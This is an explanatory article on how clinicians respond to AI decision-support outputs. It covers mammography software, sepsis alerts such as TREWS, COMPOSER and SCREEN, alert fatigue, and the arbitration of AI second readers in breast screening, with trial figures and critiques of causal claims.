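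Taib and colleagues chose cases on which the software was wrong, so their figures show the harm its errors do, not its overall effect on readers' performance. Trusting an unmarked image is reasonable when the software misses few cancers, although it harms the women whose cancers the software does miss. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) found that radiologists with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and that they detected cancer more accurately. Hall (2025), in *Mammography Study*, reports that the 12 radiologists in that study read 150 mammograms and that their AUC was 4% higher with the software. This narrower attention helps when the marks are in the right place, but it may lead radiologists to overlook a cancer that has no mark.

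There is little evidence that doctors catch more of a language model's mistakes when it explains its reasoning in prose. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), physicians gave a diagnosis, then answered again after seeing a language model's response and a third time after seeing its reasoning. When the response was biased, their second answers often stayed the same or got worse, and seeing the reasoning did not help. The physicians tended to rate the biased responses poorly, so many seem to have sensed a problem. The odds ratio was 46, but its confidence interval ran from 6 to 5,868, so the size of the effect is almost unknown. The measure also groups physicians whose answers did not change with those whose answers got worse, even though keeping a correct answer is the right response to bad advice.

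*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that explanations in general do not consistently reduce over-reliance and sometimes increase trust in a wrong output. It also reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which suggests that a quick way to verify a flag may be more useful than a long justification of it.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from a language model that is right. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot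 in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) mentions a later trial of the same model that did find a modest improvement. That model is now old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes may be harder for a doctor to spot.

### Numbers, labels, heat maps and lists

A score from 0 to 100 is often not a percentage, although it looks like one. In Pesapane's example, an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. At Emory, only a quarter of the patients who reached a sepsis score of 37 had sepsis. A true probability is easier to interpret, but it already includes the average patient's risk. A clinician who multiplies the pre-test odds by it, as if it were a likelihood ratio, counts that risk twice.

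A two-value label avoids these problems but discards information, since a borderline case and an obvious one get the same label. How useful each label is depends on the threshold. Kuang, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, interviewed 20 doctors at a public clinic in Singapore. Software there labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal" and displayed a heat map colouring the areas that contributed to the result. Doctors could act on a "normal" X-ray at once and send the patient home, with a radiologist's report to follow by the next day. A radiologist reported on "abnormal" X-rays the same day.

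The doctors liked the "normal" label because patients could leave sooner. With "abnormal" ones, many preferred to wait for the radiologist, because they felt the software called too many things abnormal. Their caution makes sense in light of the odds rule. The clinic had lowered the threshold so that the software would miss few abnormal X-rays, which gave a sensitivity of 93.2% and a specificity of 71.7% in validation. At those figures, an "abnormal" label multiplies the odds by 3.3, while a "normal" label divides them by more than 10:

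| Doctor's suspicion beforehand | After "abnormal" | After "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.5% |
| 20% | 45% | 2% |
| 50% | 77% | 9% |

The table assumes that the doctor's suspicion comes from the patient's story and examination. A doctor who has already studied the X-ray should adjust that suspicion less in response to the software's result, because the software used the same image.

The software may have overcalled abnormalities more often in use than in validation. Over ten weeks in 2025, it labelled 70% of 587 X-rays abnormal. If it was as accurate as in validation, nearly two-thirds of all 587 were truly abnormal, which seems high for a primary care clinic.

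Doctors who felt confident in reading X-rays used the software to confirm what they saw and went ahead without waiting for the report. Those who felt less sure waited, partly out of concern about legal consequences, so the software's second opinion was least likely to be acted on by the doctors who most needed one. The wait was also fairly short at this clinic, where a report normally took about an hour and up to three on busy days. These findings come from interviews, and Kuang and colleagues did not check the doctors' accounts against patients' records.

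Doctors found heat maps helpful when they highlighted a single area, but when several areas lit up, one doctor reported "scratching my head" and being unable to decide. Doctors also pointed out that the software had no access to earlier X-rays, so it still marked a patch of pneumonia that was clearing up as abnormal. *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found that health professionals often name heat maps and explanations of individual cases as reasons to trust a system. But more trust is better only when the output is right. A heat map shows where the software found something but not why it matters, and Pesapane warns that it can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

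Larsson, Siira and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI-based triage in primary care*, interviewed 14 doctors, nurses, psychologists and social workers in southern Sweden in 2023. Patients filled in an online questionnaire, which the software turned into a summary, an urgency rating and a list of possible diagnoses. Staff often only glanced at this output. They preferred to read what patients had written in their own words and used that to prepare for the consultation. Some found the list of diagnoses overwhelming or irrelevant, and some professions saw little relevance in the urgency rating.

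There is a good argument for what the staff did, though it may partly have been under-reliance. The summary and the list came from the patient's own answers, so they gave little new evidence to a nurse who had read those answers. When patients wrote only that a child had spots or a fever, the software had little information either. But a list can remind a doctor of a disease they hadn't considered, and the staff who skipped it gave up that benefit. Larsson and colleagues did not measure whether the staff or the software judged patients more accurately, and the staff knew of no formal evaluation that had.

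### Reading before or after the software

Pesapane advises trainees to form their own reading before they open the software's output. That reading serves as their prior in the odds rule. Someone who sees the output first can no longer say how suspicious they would have been without it, so they can't tell whether it has added anything.

There is little evidence that making an independent first reading protects clinicians from being misled by AI. In one part of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, 35 radiologists read 50 X-rays without the software and then read them again with it. Across the whole experiment, the researchers found no evidence that the order of reading affected accuracy. The physicians in the study of rare blood diseases also answered before they saw the language model's response, and biased responses still misled some of them. An independent first reading records what the clinician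 thought, but it doesn't teach them how much to revise that judgment afterwards. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that Gommers, a researcher on the 2025 eye-tracking study, is now comparing marks that appear as soon as the reader opens the images with marks that appear only on request.

With many triage algorithms, clinicians inevitably learn the software's assessment before they form their own. A sepsis alert often reaches a doctor who isn't thinking about that patient. A radiologist who takes the top image from a prioritised worklist already knows that the software found it suspicious, even if the score stays hidden until the radiologist has finished reading the image.

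### From test cases to routine work

Wrong advice was far more common in these experiments than it should be in a working hospital. It made up 12 of 40 suggestions for Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists, and the software was wrong on 28 of 60 mammograms in Taib and colleagues' study. It isn't clear whether the experiments understate or overstate the danger. They may understate it because people who see frequent errors may become warier than they would be at work. But readers in a test also can't examine the patient, call a colleague or ask for another scan, any of which might catch a mistake, so the experiments may overstate it.

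Most of the experiments also test people who are new to the software. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, radiologists rejected 30% of positive flags at first and 12% by the second year. They would therefore have seemed more sceptical in a test run in the first month than in one run two years later. The hospital data can't show whether the change was for the better, because the radiologists could have learned when the software was right or simply stopped checking.

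## What decides whether staff act on a flag

The response rate is the share of flags on which staff take the intended action. For that to happen, someone has to see the flag, open it, believe it, and then either order a test or start a treatment, or pass the flag to someone who can. A nurse with several patients may not open the flag at all, while a radiologist in a reading experiment has little to do but look at the image and the software's output.

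### Where flags drop out

In *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, Sears, Coughlin and colleagues (2024) counted alerts at each step of sepsis screening in a children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan. Software adds up points for abnormal vital signs, and at 32 points it prompts the child's nurse to answer seven questions about possible sepsis. If the answers score at least 4 out of 10, it pages a doctor or nurse practitioner to a short bedside meeting, known as a huddle.

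| | Nov 2019 to Jan 2020 | Nov 2020 to Jan 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 895 | 925 |
| Of these, repeats | 486 | 473 |
| Screens completed by nurses | 503 | 532 |
| Huddles | 40 | 12 |

Nurses completed the questions for just over half of the alerts. This share understates how often they eventually completed them, because an unanswered alert comes back and is counted again each time. For example, when a nurse asked for more time, the alert returned after 20 minutes.

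The much larger drop, from about 500 screens to a few dozen huddles or fewer, is partly what the hospital wanted, because the questions are meant to weed out false alerts. False alerts were common. Between 12% and 15% of alerts followed routine care such as breathing treatments, and one chart recorded a heart rate of 531 while a child was having chest-vest physiotherapy. But the counts don't show how many of the screened-out children had sepsis, so we can't tell whether staff were filtering sensibly or relying on the alerts too little. The two winters are also hard to compare, because the alerts came from 406 children in the first and only 140 in the second.

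Of the 39 doctors and nurse practitioners who answered a survey, 82% said the team had usually recognised sepsis and begun treatment before a flag reached a huddle, although 44% said huddles changed the child's care anyway. Delays also occurred even when staff believed the flag. Among 92 nurses, 70% reported delays in writing orders, and 59% reported delays while a junior clinician consulted a senior one.

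Acknowledging an alert is easier than acting on it. SCREEN, a randomised trial at five Saudi hospitals, tested a sepsis alert that went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team. Its protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, required both the bedside nurse and a doctor to acknowledge the alert. Critical Care Reviews' *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* reports that nurses did so for 73% of flagged patients and doctors for 72%. Within 12 hours of the alert, staff had tested lactate in 14% of flagged patients and given intravenous fluids to 14%. Many of the others may not have needed either.

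The response rate that a hospital reports therefore depends heavily on which step it counts:

| System | What counts as a response | Share |
|---|---|---|
| COMPOSER | Nurse selects any reply | 94% of alerts |
| COMPOSER | Nurse replies that they will notify the doctor | about 55% of alerts |
| TREWS | Clinician records a judgement at any time | 89% of flagged visits |
| TREWS | Clinician records a judgement within three hours | 73% of flagged visits |
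| TREWS | Clinician records that the patient has sepsis | 34% of flagged visits |
| SCREEN | Nurse acknowledges the alert | 73% of flagged patients |
| SCREEN | Staff test lactate within 12 hours | 14% of flagged patients |
| Michigan children's unit | Nurse completes the questions | 56% of alerts (first winter) |
| Michigan children's unit | Team holds a huddle | 4% of alerts (first winter) |

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023. It contrasts this with TREWS, the sepsis alert developed at Johns Hopkins, and gives much of the credit for the difference to the nurses and intensive care doctors who helped design TREWS from the start. That may be right, but the 13% is not directly comparable with the 89% figure for TREWS, which counts a visit as answered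 if a clinician recorded a judgement, however many hours later.

### Time on shift

Some software sends no alerts, so clinicians decide when to consult it. One example is SHAKED, an emergency department decision aid built on several language models. In *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, Yesil (2026) summarises an evaluation published in Nature Medicine that followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel units of one emergency department. Only one unit's doctors had SHAKED.

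Use of SHAKED fell from 68% to 30% over the study. With each further hour on shift, the odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% (odds ratio 0.72). If that trend held steady, a doctor with an even chance of opening SHAKED at the start of a shift would have a 21% chance after four hours and a 7% chance after eight.

Yesil attributes the declining use to tiredness. That is a reasonable explanation for the fall within a shift, but doctors eight hours in also tend to have more patients waiting and fewer decisions left to make about those they have already seen. A pattern within shifts can't by itself explain a fall over four weeks, because every week includes both the early and late hours of shifts. Some doctors probably tried the software while it was new and then lost interest.

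Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so poor advice doesn't seem to have put doctors off. Their odds of using SHAKED were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that they were weighing the likely benefit against the time it took.

Patients stayed 4.9 hours on average in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes quicker in the unit with SHAKED, a difference that could be due to chance (P = 0.077). Low use makes these results hard to interpret. If doctors open a tool for half of their patients, the average benefit across the unit is only half the benefit to those patients. So the evaluation gives good evidence on whether doctors will keep opening such a tool unprompted, but less on what it would do for patients if they did.

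Time of day also mattered for TREWS, which does send alerts. Clinicians at the five Johns Hopkins hospitals were more likely to answer an alert within three hours if it appeared between 7 a.m. and 3 p.m. When they answered an alert about a patient who did have sepsis, they were more likely to wrongly dismiss it in the evening or at night. They were less likely to answer an alert if there had been a high number of TREWS alerts in the previous 24 hours, but a high number of new admissions to the unit made no clear difference. New admissions are a crude measure of how busy a unit is, so workload could still matter. The finding about earlier alerts suggests that clinicians have less attention for each flag when there are more of them.

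### What "alert fatigue" means

Hospitals often attribute ignored alerts to "alert fatigue", a term that covers several different problems. Staff may ignore alerts because there are too many, because they are irrelevant, or because they come at bad times. If number is the problem, response rates should fall as alerts multiply, even when the alerts are as accurate as before. If irrelevance is the problem, response rates should be low even for a rare alert that is usually wrong or meant for someone else. If timing is the problem, response rates for the same alert should depend on when it arrives.

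*Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospital sites. The alerts were mostly about prescribing and routine care, not the output of triage algorithms. All three explanations came up in the interviews. One doctor compared clearing alerts to playing whack-a-mole. Another no longer read certain alerts because they had never been relevant. A third described opening a chart with a specific goal and meeting an alert about the patient's resuscitation plan, which would have been reasonable at another time.

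Evidence from sepsis alerts in clinical use suggests that the number of alerts matters, but not on its own. The fall in TREWS responses after a day with many alerts fits the explanation that frequent alerts wear clinicians down. But clinicians who had recently answered a TREWS alert were 22% more likely to answer the next one in time, the opposite of what that explanation predicts, although they may just be people who tend to answer alerts. Nurses who received COMPOSER alerts, at fewer than two a month each, responded in much the same way throughout the first five months. The effects of number and irrelevance are also hard to separate in practice, because a hospital that lowers its threshold to catch more cases of a rare condition mostly adds false flags.

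These problems need different remedies. Silencing repeats reduces the number of alerts but doesn't fix a badly timed one. A rule of "fewer alerts" would also have ruled out a useful alert that some of the Australian doctors wanted, to tell them when all of a patient's blood results were back, because they spent so much time checking.

Newton and colleagues also found that quick dismissals are a poor measure of fatigue. Many doctors recognised a familiar alert from its title or colour, closed it at once and did not feel tired by it. Some of these alerts still served as a useful reminder. Other doctors read alerts carefully and felt worn out by the effort of working out the right response. A hospital that tracks only how fast staff close alerts would count the first group as fatigued and miss the second. Interviews with 20 volunteers are enough to show that click data are ambiguous, but not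 to establish how common each experience is.

### Pop-ups and icons

An interruptive alert, such as a pop-up, stops the clinician's work on the computer until they respond. A passive alert, such as an icon or a coloured label, doesn't interrupt them, so they have to notice it themselves. Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, compared the two in neurology clinics at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Software flagged patients at raised risk of a suicide attempt, and random assignment determined whether the doctor got a pop-up or a passive notice in the chart. Doctors decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive notice.

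The same model produced both kinds of flag, so the gap comes from the form of the alert rather than its accuracy. The trial measured decisions to screen, not whether screening prevented harm. It also can't show how doctors would respond if every clinic and every risk model used pop-ups. Even in this trial, more than half of the visits with a pop-up did not lead to screening.

TREWS flags are passive, but clinicians still eventually answered 89% of them. The icon sits in the patient list, which staff look at anyway. Clicking it opens a page that shows the reasons for the alert and the state of the patient's treatment, and prompts them to say whether the patient has sepsis. The hospitals also trained staff before the launch, and the project team sent weekly emails on how each unit was responding. A passive notice can evidently work if it appears where clinicians already look and somebody follows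 up on it.

*Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, similarly found a clear difference between decision support that hospitals had built into everyday work and software that only delivered passive alerts. In one of the studies it covers, prompts triggered by an algorithm raised the share of patients with a documented conversation about serious illness from 3.4% to 13.5%. TREWS counts as built in by this standard, even though it never interrupts anyone.

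Staff at one of the TREWS hospitals had previously worked with a pop-up alert, which *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes as a simple rule that fired when a patient had at least two signs of inflammation and one of organ damage. TREWS changed both the form of the alert and the method of detecting sepsis, so its record there doesn't show whether staff prefer icons to pop-ups. Interrupting staff is easiest to justify when flags are rare, usually right and urgent.

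### Nurses, doctors and pharmacists

COMPOSER's alerts go to nurses, who have to pass the concern on to a doctor. In San Diego, nurses received about 235 alerts a month. For about 55%, they replied that they would notify the doctor immediately, and they closed 5.9% without replying. For most of the rest, they answered that treatment or tests were already under way or that they did not suspect infection. The 45% that nurses did not escalate therefore include alerts they had good reason not to pass on. The 55% is based on what nurses said they would do, and they may have notified the doctor late or not at all in some of those cases.

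Nurses had relatively few false alerts to filter, partly because COMPOSER marks a case as indeterminate instead of flagging it when the patient's data differ too much from the software's training data. Boussina and colleagues cite an earlier finding that this reduces false alarms by 75%.

Sending a flag to a second person can help if that person controls the next step. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial with 598 sepsis patients in an American emergency department. For 285 of them, the record displayed a sepsis flag and the system notified a pharmacist. These patients received antibiotics a median of 2.3 hours after arrival, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. They also spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. The flag came from the first version of Epic's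 sepsis model, which had done poorly in tests of accuracy. The pharmacist may therefore have mattered as much as the flag, but their effects can't be separated because the trial tested them together.

### Why prompt responses go with better outcomes

The best-known evidence for TREWS is that fewer patients died when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The system monitored 590,736 patients, and the comparison covered the 6,877 with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics. Because clinicians chose which alerts to confirm, death rates could have differed even if the alert had no effect.

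A hypothetical hospital shows how this could happen. It has 200 patients with sepsis and an alert that has no effect on their survival. Half have obvious signs of infection, and 10% of these die. The other half have a confusing picture, and 20% of these die. Staff promptly confirm the alert for 90 of the obvious cases and 30 of the confusing ones. Of the 120 patients with a prompt confirmation, 15 die (12.5%). Of the other 80, 15 also die (about 19%). The alert therefore wrongly appears to cut mortality by about six percentage points.

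Something similar happened with TREWS. Among patients with sepsis, clinicians were more likely to dismiss the alert if the patient lacked key symptoms or was severely ill overall. The researchers adjusted for symptoms and severity, which should remove part of the problem, but they could adjust only for what was in the record, which often leaves out a doctor's bedside impression. A well-staffed ward may also both answer alerts faster and give better care in other ways. Prompt confirmation was associated with antibiotic orders 1.85 hours earlier, but a doctor who has already decided to give antibiotics will confirm the alert and write the order at about the same time.

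In COMPOSER's records, the association between nurses' replies to alerts and faster treatment probably comes mostly from patients who looked ill enough to get fast treatment anyway. Boussina and colleagues found that when the nurse had promised to notify the doctor, patients with sepsis got antibiotics about 20 hours sooner than the baseline in their statistical model. The figure was about 19 hours when the nurse had replied that treatment or tests were already in progress, and the alert can hardly have prompted care that was already under way.

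Comparing all patients before and after a launch avoids singling out the prompt responders, but it requires estimating what would have happened without the software. In San Diego, 10.3% of sepsis patients died in hospital before COMPOSER and 9.5% afterwards. The published reduction is 1.9 percentage points because the statistical model projected that mortality would otherwise have risen to 11.4%, so more than half of the estimated benefit rests on that projection. *Digital innovation in healthcare* studied 718,000 patients at four English hospital trusts and found lower mortality at every trust after the change. After adjustment for existing trends, the fall was significant at only two of the three trusts that had introduced sepsis screening tools.

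### Randomised trials of sepsis alerts

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients' alerts staff can see, before anyone knows how staff will respond. *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality* (Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck, 2025) pooled seven such trials, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death with alerts was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), and patients in the alert groups got antibiotics about five minutes sooner on average. Both differences could be due to chance. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was too weak to recommend screening for sepsis.

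Kim, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, reached a more favourable conclusion. Across the 22 studies they reviewed, only one of them randomised, the risk of death was 19% lower with an alert system (interval 9% to 29% lower). The two reviews' estimates differ less in size than in certainty. The randomised trials were too small to detect a reduction of that size reliably. The observational studies were large enough, but they had a bias that adding more patients would not remove. An alert can prompt staff to diagnose milder cases of sepsis that they would otherwise have missed, which lowers mortality among patients diagnosed with sepsis even if the same number of people die.

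An alert can save less time in a hospital that already treats patients quickly. The 2026 review that describes the pharmacist trial also covers a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning alert at a Thai hospital. The share of sepsis patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. The American emergency department had far more time to save, because patients without the flag waited a median of three hours.

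SCREEN was many times larger than all the pooled trials combined, and its results came out after Ein Alshaeba and colleagues had finished their search. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, enrolled 60,055 patients. The alert used a simple rule, not a learned model, and fired when a patient had two of three warning signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state) within 12 hours. At first it ran on every ward without showing staff the alerts. Then, every two or three months, staff on another randomly chosen group of wards began to see them, until staff on all the wards did.

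On wards with visible alerts, 3.2% of patients died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% on wards with silent ones. After adjustment for ward and time period, the risk was 15% lower with visible alerts (interval 7% to 23%). Sensible Medicine's *sepsis screening decreases mortality* criticizes the paper for not discussing the lack of a raw difference or whether the effect is large enough to matter.

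Adjustment is reasonable because visible alerts came later in the trial by design, and the trial ran through the pandemic. COVID-19 was the diagnosis on admission for 11.8% of patients on wards with visible alerts and 5.2% on the others, so a raw comparison is biased against the alert. But the estimated benefit then depends entirely on how well a statistical model separates the effect of the alert from that of a changing epidemic. The same adjusted analysis also found more cardiac arrest calls, more patients starting dialysis and more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often spreads after antibiotic treatment, so accepting its finding of fewer deaths means taking these possible harms seriously too.

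The alert changed what staff did, though not by much. Within 12 hours, 14.4% of flagged patients received intravenous fluids where staff could see the alert, compared with 6.8% where they couldn't. For lactate tests, the figures were 14.2% and 10.3%. Staff had also acknowledged alerts for about 12% of flagged patients in the silent group, probably partly because patients moved between wards, so these differences may understate the alert's effect.

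In another trial, at an American teaching hospital, staff mostly accepted the diagnosis but did not follow the recommended treatment. The hospital randomised 1,123 ward patients with signs of severe sepsis to a live or a silent alert. The hospital texted live alerts to specially trained nurses who help with deteriorating patients across the hospital, and to the doctors on medical teams. Surgical teams had opted out. Doctors ordered new antibiotics within three hours for 35% of patients with a live alert and 37% of those with a silent one. About two-thirds of patients in both groups were already on antibiotics when the alert fired, so it could add little. The hospital also stopped the trial early to extend the alert to everyone, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

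The alerts were fairly accurate, and 61% were correct. The hospital then surveyed doctors about individual alerts, and 26 of the replies concerned patients who did have severe sepsis. Only two of those 26 doctors had given the recommended volume of intravenous fluid. Most of the others feared overloading the patient with fluid or thought the patient's blood pressure wasn't low enough to justify so much. Only 17% disputed that the patient had sepsis.

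## What happens when clinician and algorithm disagree

A doctor who disagrees with a sepsis alert can leave it unanswered, and usually nobody checks whether the doctor was right. In breast screening, reviewers settle disagreements and record a decision, and later cancer diagnoses help show which decisions were wrong. Screening therefore offers some of the best evidence on how staff respond to flags they doubt and how often they are right to reject them.

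### Arbitration when software is the second reader

Warren and colleagues compared two ways of reading the mammograms of 50,000 women from two NHS screening centres in London. The human arm used the recorded decisions of the two original readers. The AI arm kept the first reader's decision and replaced the second reader with software made by Google. In both arms, whenever a centre's rules called for arbitration, a pair from a group of 22 NHS readers reviewed the case afresh. The pair looked at the mammogram and any earlier ones, then at the first reader's notes and either the second reader's notes or, in the AI arm, the boxes the software had drawn around suspicious areas. The software displayed no score and gave no reasons.

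The analysis covers 45,602 women, after excluding the 8.7% of cases that the software could not process, such as those with implants. Doctors diagnosed cancer in 723 of these women within 39 months. That period is long enough to include cancers that the original screening missed. These are either interval cancers, which are found between screenings, usually through symptoms, or next-round cancers, which are found at the following screening three years later. Recalling the women with missed cancers at the original screening could have led to earlier diagnoses.

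In this table, "before arbitration" counts a woman as recalled if either reader recalled her:

| | Human arm, before arbitration | Human arm, after | AI arm, before arbitration | AI arm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers found at the original screening (352) | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Sensitivity for interval cancers (136) | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
| Sensitivity for next-round cancers (235) | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
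| Specificity | 91.3% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 96.8% |

The 100% is true by definition, since at least one of the original readers had recalled each of those women.

Before arbitration, the AI arm had caught 124 interval and next-round cancers and the human arm 51. Arbitration removed most of that lead, leaving 31 and 21. Final overall sensitivity was 49.2% in the AI arm and 48.0% in the human arm, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures look low only because they include cancers that the original screening missed. The study met its main aim of showing that replacing the second reader would not lower sensitivity or specificity by more than five percentage points.

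### What arbitration prevented

Without arbitration, the centres would have had to recall about 13% of women in the AI arm, because one reader's suspicion would have been enough. With arbitration, they would recall 3.9%. That spares about 3,900 women without cancer from further imaging and, for some, a biopsy. In exchange, the arbitrators dismissed 117 of the 473 cancers that the first reader or the software had recalled, or one for every 33 women spared. In the human arm, they spared about 2,300 women and dismissed 56 of 403 cancers, or one for every 42. (These counts are calculated from the published percentages.)

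The exchange looks worse in the AI arm mainly because the software flagged more cancers that were hard to see. Of the cancers the original screening found, arbitrators dismissed 24 in the AI arm and 26 in the human arm.

Arbitrators had a difficult job in both arms, since only 584 of the 8,732 arbitrated cases, about one in 15, involved cancer. When the software had recalled a woman without cancer and the case went to arbitration, the arbitrators overruled the software in 2,307 of 3,124 cases (74%).

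### One centre's arbitrations more than doubled

The cost of adding the software depended heavily on each centre's rules. Centre 1 arbitrates only disagreements, while Centre 2 arbitrates every proposed recall.

| | Centre 1 (disagreements only) | Centre 2 (every recall) |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrations, human arm | 891 | 2,558 |
| Arbitrations, AI arm | 2,158 | 3,125 |
| Increase | 142% | 22% |
| Final recall rate, human arm | 4.3% | 4.1% |
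| Final recall rate, AI arm | 3.7% | 4.2% |

Readers at Centre 2 recalled women more readily than those at Centre 1, probably because they knew colleagues would check every recall. Of the women without cancer at Centre 2, 11.2% had been recalled by at least one of the two original readers, compared with 6.4% at Centre 1. The software performed much the same at both centres. Readers at Centre 2 already sent many cases to arbitration before it was added, whereas at Centre 1 its decisions often differed from those of a first reader who recalled few women.

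Centre 1's extra work also brought a benefit, as its final recall rate fell. A likely reason is that when two human readers agreed on a recall, the woman went for tests without further review. In the AI arm, more of these cases became disagreements, and arbitrators could reverse the recall.

Replacing the second reader with software cuts the number of ordinary readings by 46%, rather than by half, because cases that the software can't process still need two people. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at Centre 1 and 44% at Centre 2, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. But on that assumption, the reduction calculated from their counts of readings and arbitrations is only about a third at each centre. Where radiographers do much of the reading and senior radiologists do the arbitration, the software would free up radiographers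 but give the radiologists more work.

### The 93 overruled cancers

Arbitrators overruled the software on 93 women who had cancer. Of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers, 52 were found in the next screening round, and 13 had been found at the original screening. Writing for Google in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) say that the arbitrators mistakenly overruled correct decisions. They call for research on building readers' trust and explaining the software's results better.

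This is only partly fair to the arbitrators. For 84 of the 93 women, specialists had marked where the cancer was or where it later appeared, which allowed a comparison with the software's boxes:

| What the software had marked | Women |
|---|---|
| The cancer and nothing else | 24 |
| The cancer and other areas | 20 |
| One of the woman's cancers but not another | 4 |
| Only the wrong place | 36 |

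In the 36 cases in the last row, an arbitrator who examined the marked area and saw no cancer there was right about that area. The software's recall counts as correct only because the woman had a cancer somewhere else.

The same problem affects claims about early detection. Xi and Golden report that in a companion study of five screening services, the software working alone detected 25% of the interval cancers that the original readers had missed. In the arbitration study the figure was 27%, but it falls to 16% when counting only cases where the software also marked the right place.

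The arbitrators may have had poorer reasons for some of the other dismissals. They had earlier mammograms for 75% of the cancers where they overruled the software, compared with 51% of all the cases they reviewed in the AI arm. They knew that the software did not use earlier images. An area that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so they may have assumed that the software had flagged something old and harmless. That assumption will be wrong for some slow-growing cancers.

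Misplaced boxes probably made arbitrators more likely to dismiss cancers that the software had flagged. The dismissed cancers had an average of 1.27 misplaced boxes, compared with 0.52 for all women with cancer. Because the software showed no scores, arbitrators could not tell a high-scoring box from one that had barely reached the threshold. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the software, the second-lowest of five options. Twelve said it was unreliable because it marked too many calcifications (small calcium deposits, mostly benign).

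Experience might change some of this. Only one of the 22 readers had used such software before, and the readers' decisions in the study did not affect anyone's care. Equipment could matter too. Siemens machines produced 0.9% of the images used to train the software but make up 16% of the machines in the NHS programme. On Siemens images, sensitivity was 5.7 percentage points lower in the AI arm than in the human arm, although this estimate comes from only 35 women with cancer.

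### A prompt after the radiologist's own reading

Vara, software used in Germany, alerts the radiologist to a disagreement while the case is still on screen. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers its use at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The study, known as PRAIM, analysed data from 461,818 women. For 260,739 of them, at least one of the two radiologists used Vara's viewer.

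The radiologist reads the mammogram without any marks on it. If the radiologist calls it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, a prompt shows the suspicious area. The radiologist then either changes the assessment or rejects the prompt. If at least one of the two radiologists finds the mammogram suspicious, a consensus conference that includes a head radiologist decides whether to recall the woman.

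Radiologists accepted the prompt 1,077 of the 2,233 times they saw it (48%). Accepting it led to 541 recalls and 204 breast cancer diagnoses, about 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers. That may be a little too strong, because every mammogram had another reader who might have flagged the cancer.

Radiologists also sometimes overrode the software when it tagged a mammogram as normal. It gave this tag to 59% of the mammograms in the AI group, and 8,032 of these still went to a consensus conference. The conferences recalled 1,905 women, of whom 20 had cancer. About one in 95 of these recalls found a cancer, compared with more than one in three when radiologists accepted a prompt. Without the overrides, those 20 women would have left screening with an undetected cancer.

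The median reading time was 16 seconds for a mammogram tagged normal, 30 seconds for one with no tag or prompt, and 99 seconds for one that the software rated highly suspicious. It is unclear from these figures whether the software saved time overall, because the researchers could not measure reading times in the other viewing software, and mammograms tagged normal are probably easier to read anyway. The prompts themselves added little reading time. At about 70 extra seconds each, 2,233 prompts would add roughly 43 hours across the whole AI group, not counting the consensus conferences.

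### How radiologists' choices biased the German results

For each mammogram, radiologists chose between Vara's viewer and their usual one, and they could see the "normal" tags in the worklist before choosing. Some read the mammograms tagged normal in Vara's viewer, which could present them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. One practical reason was that, for part of the study, Vara's viewer lacked a way to enlarge all four images at once, which helps with suspicious cases. Another was that notes made in one viewer did not display properly in another, which was awkward at a consensus conference when colleagues had used different software.

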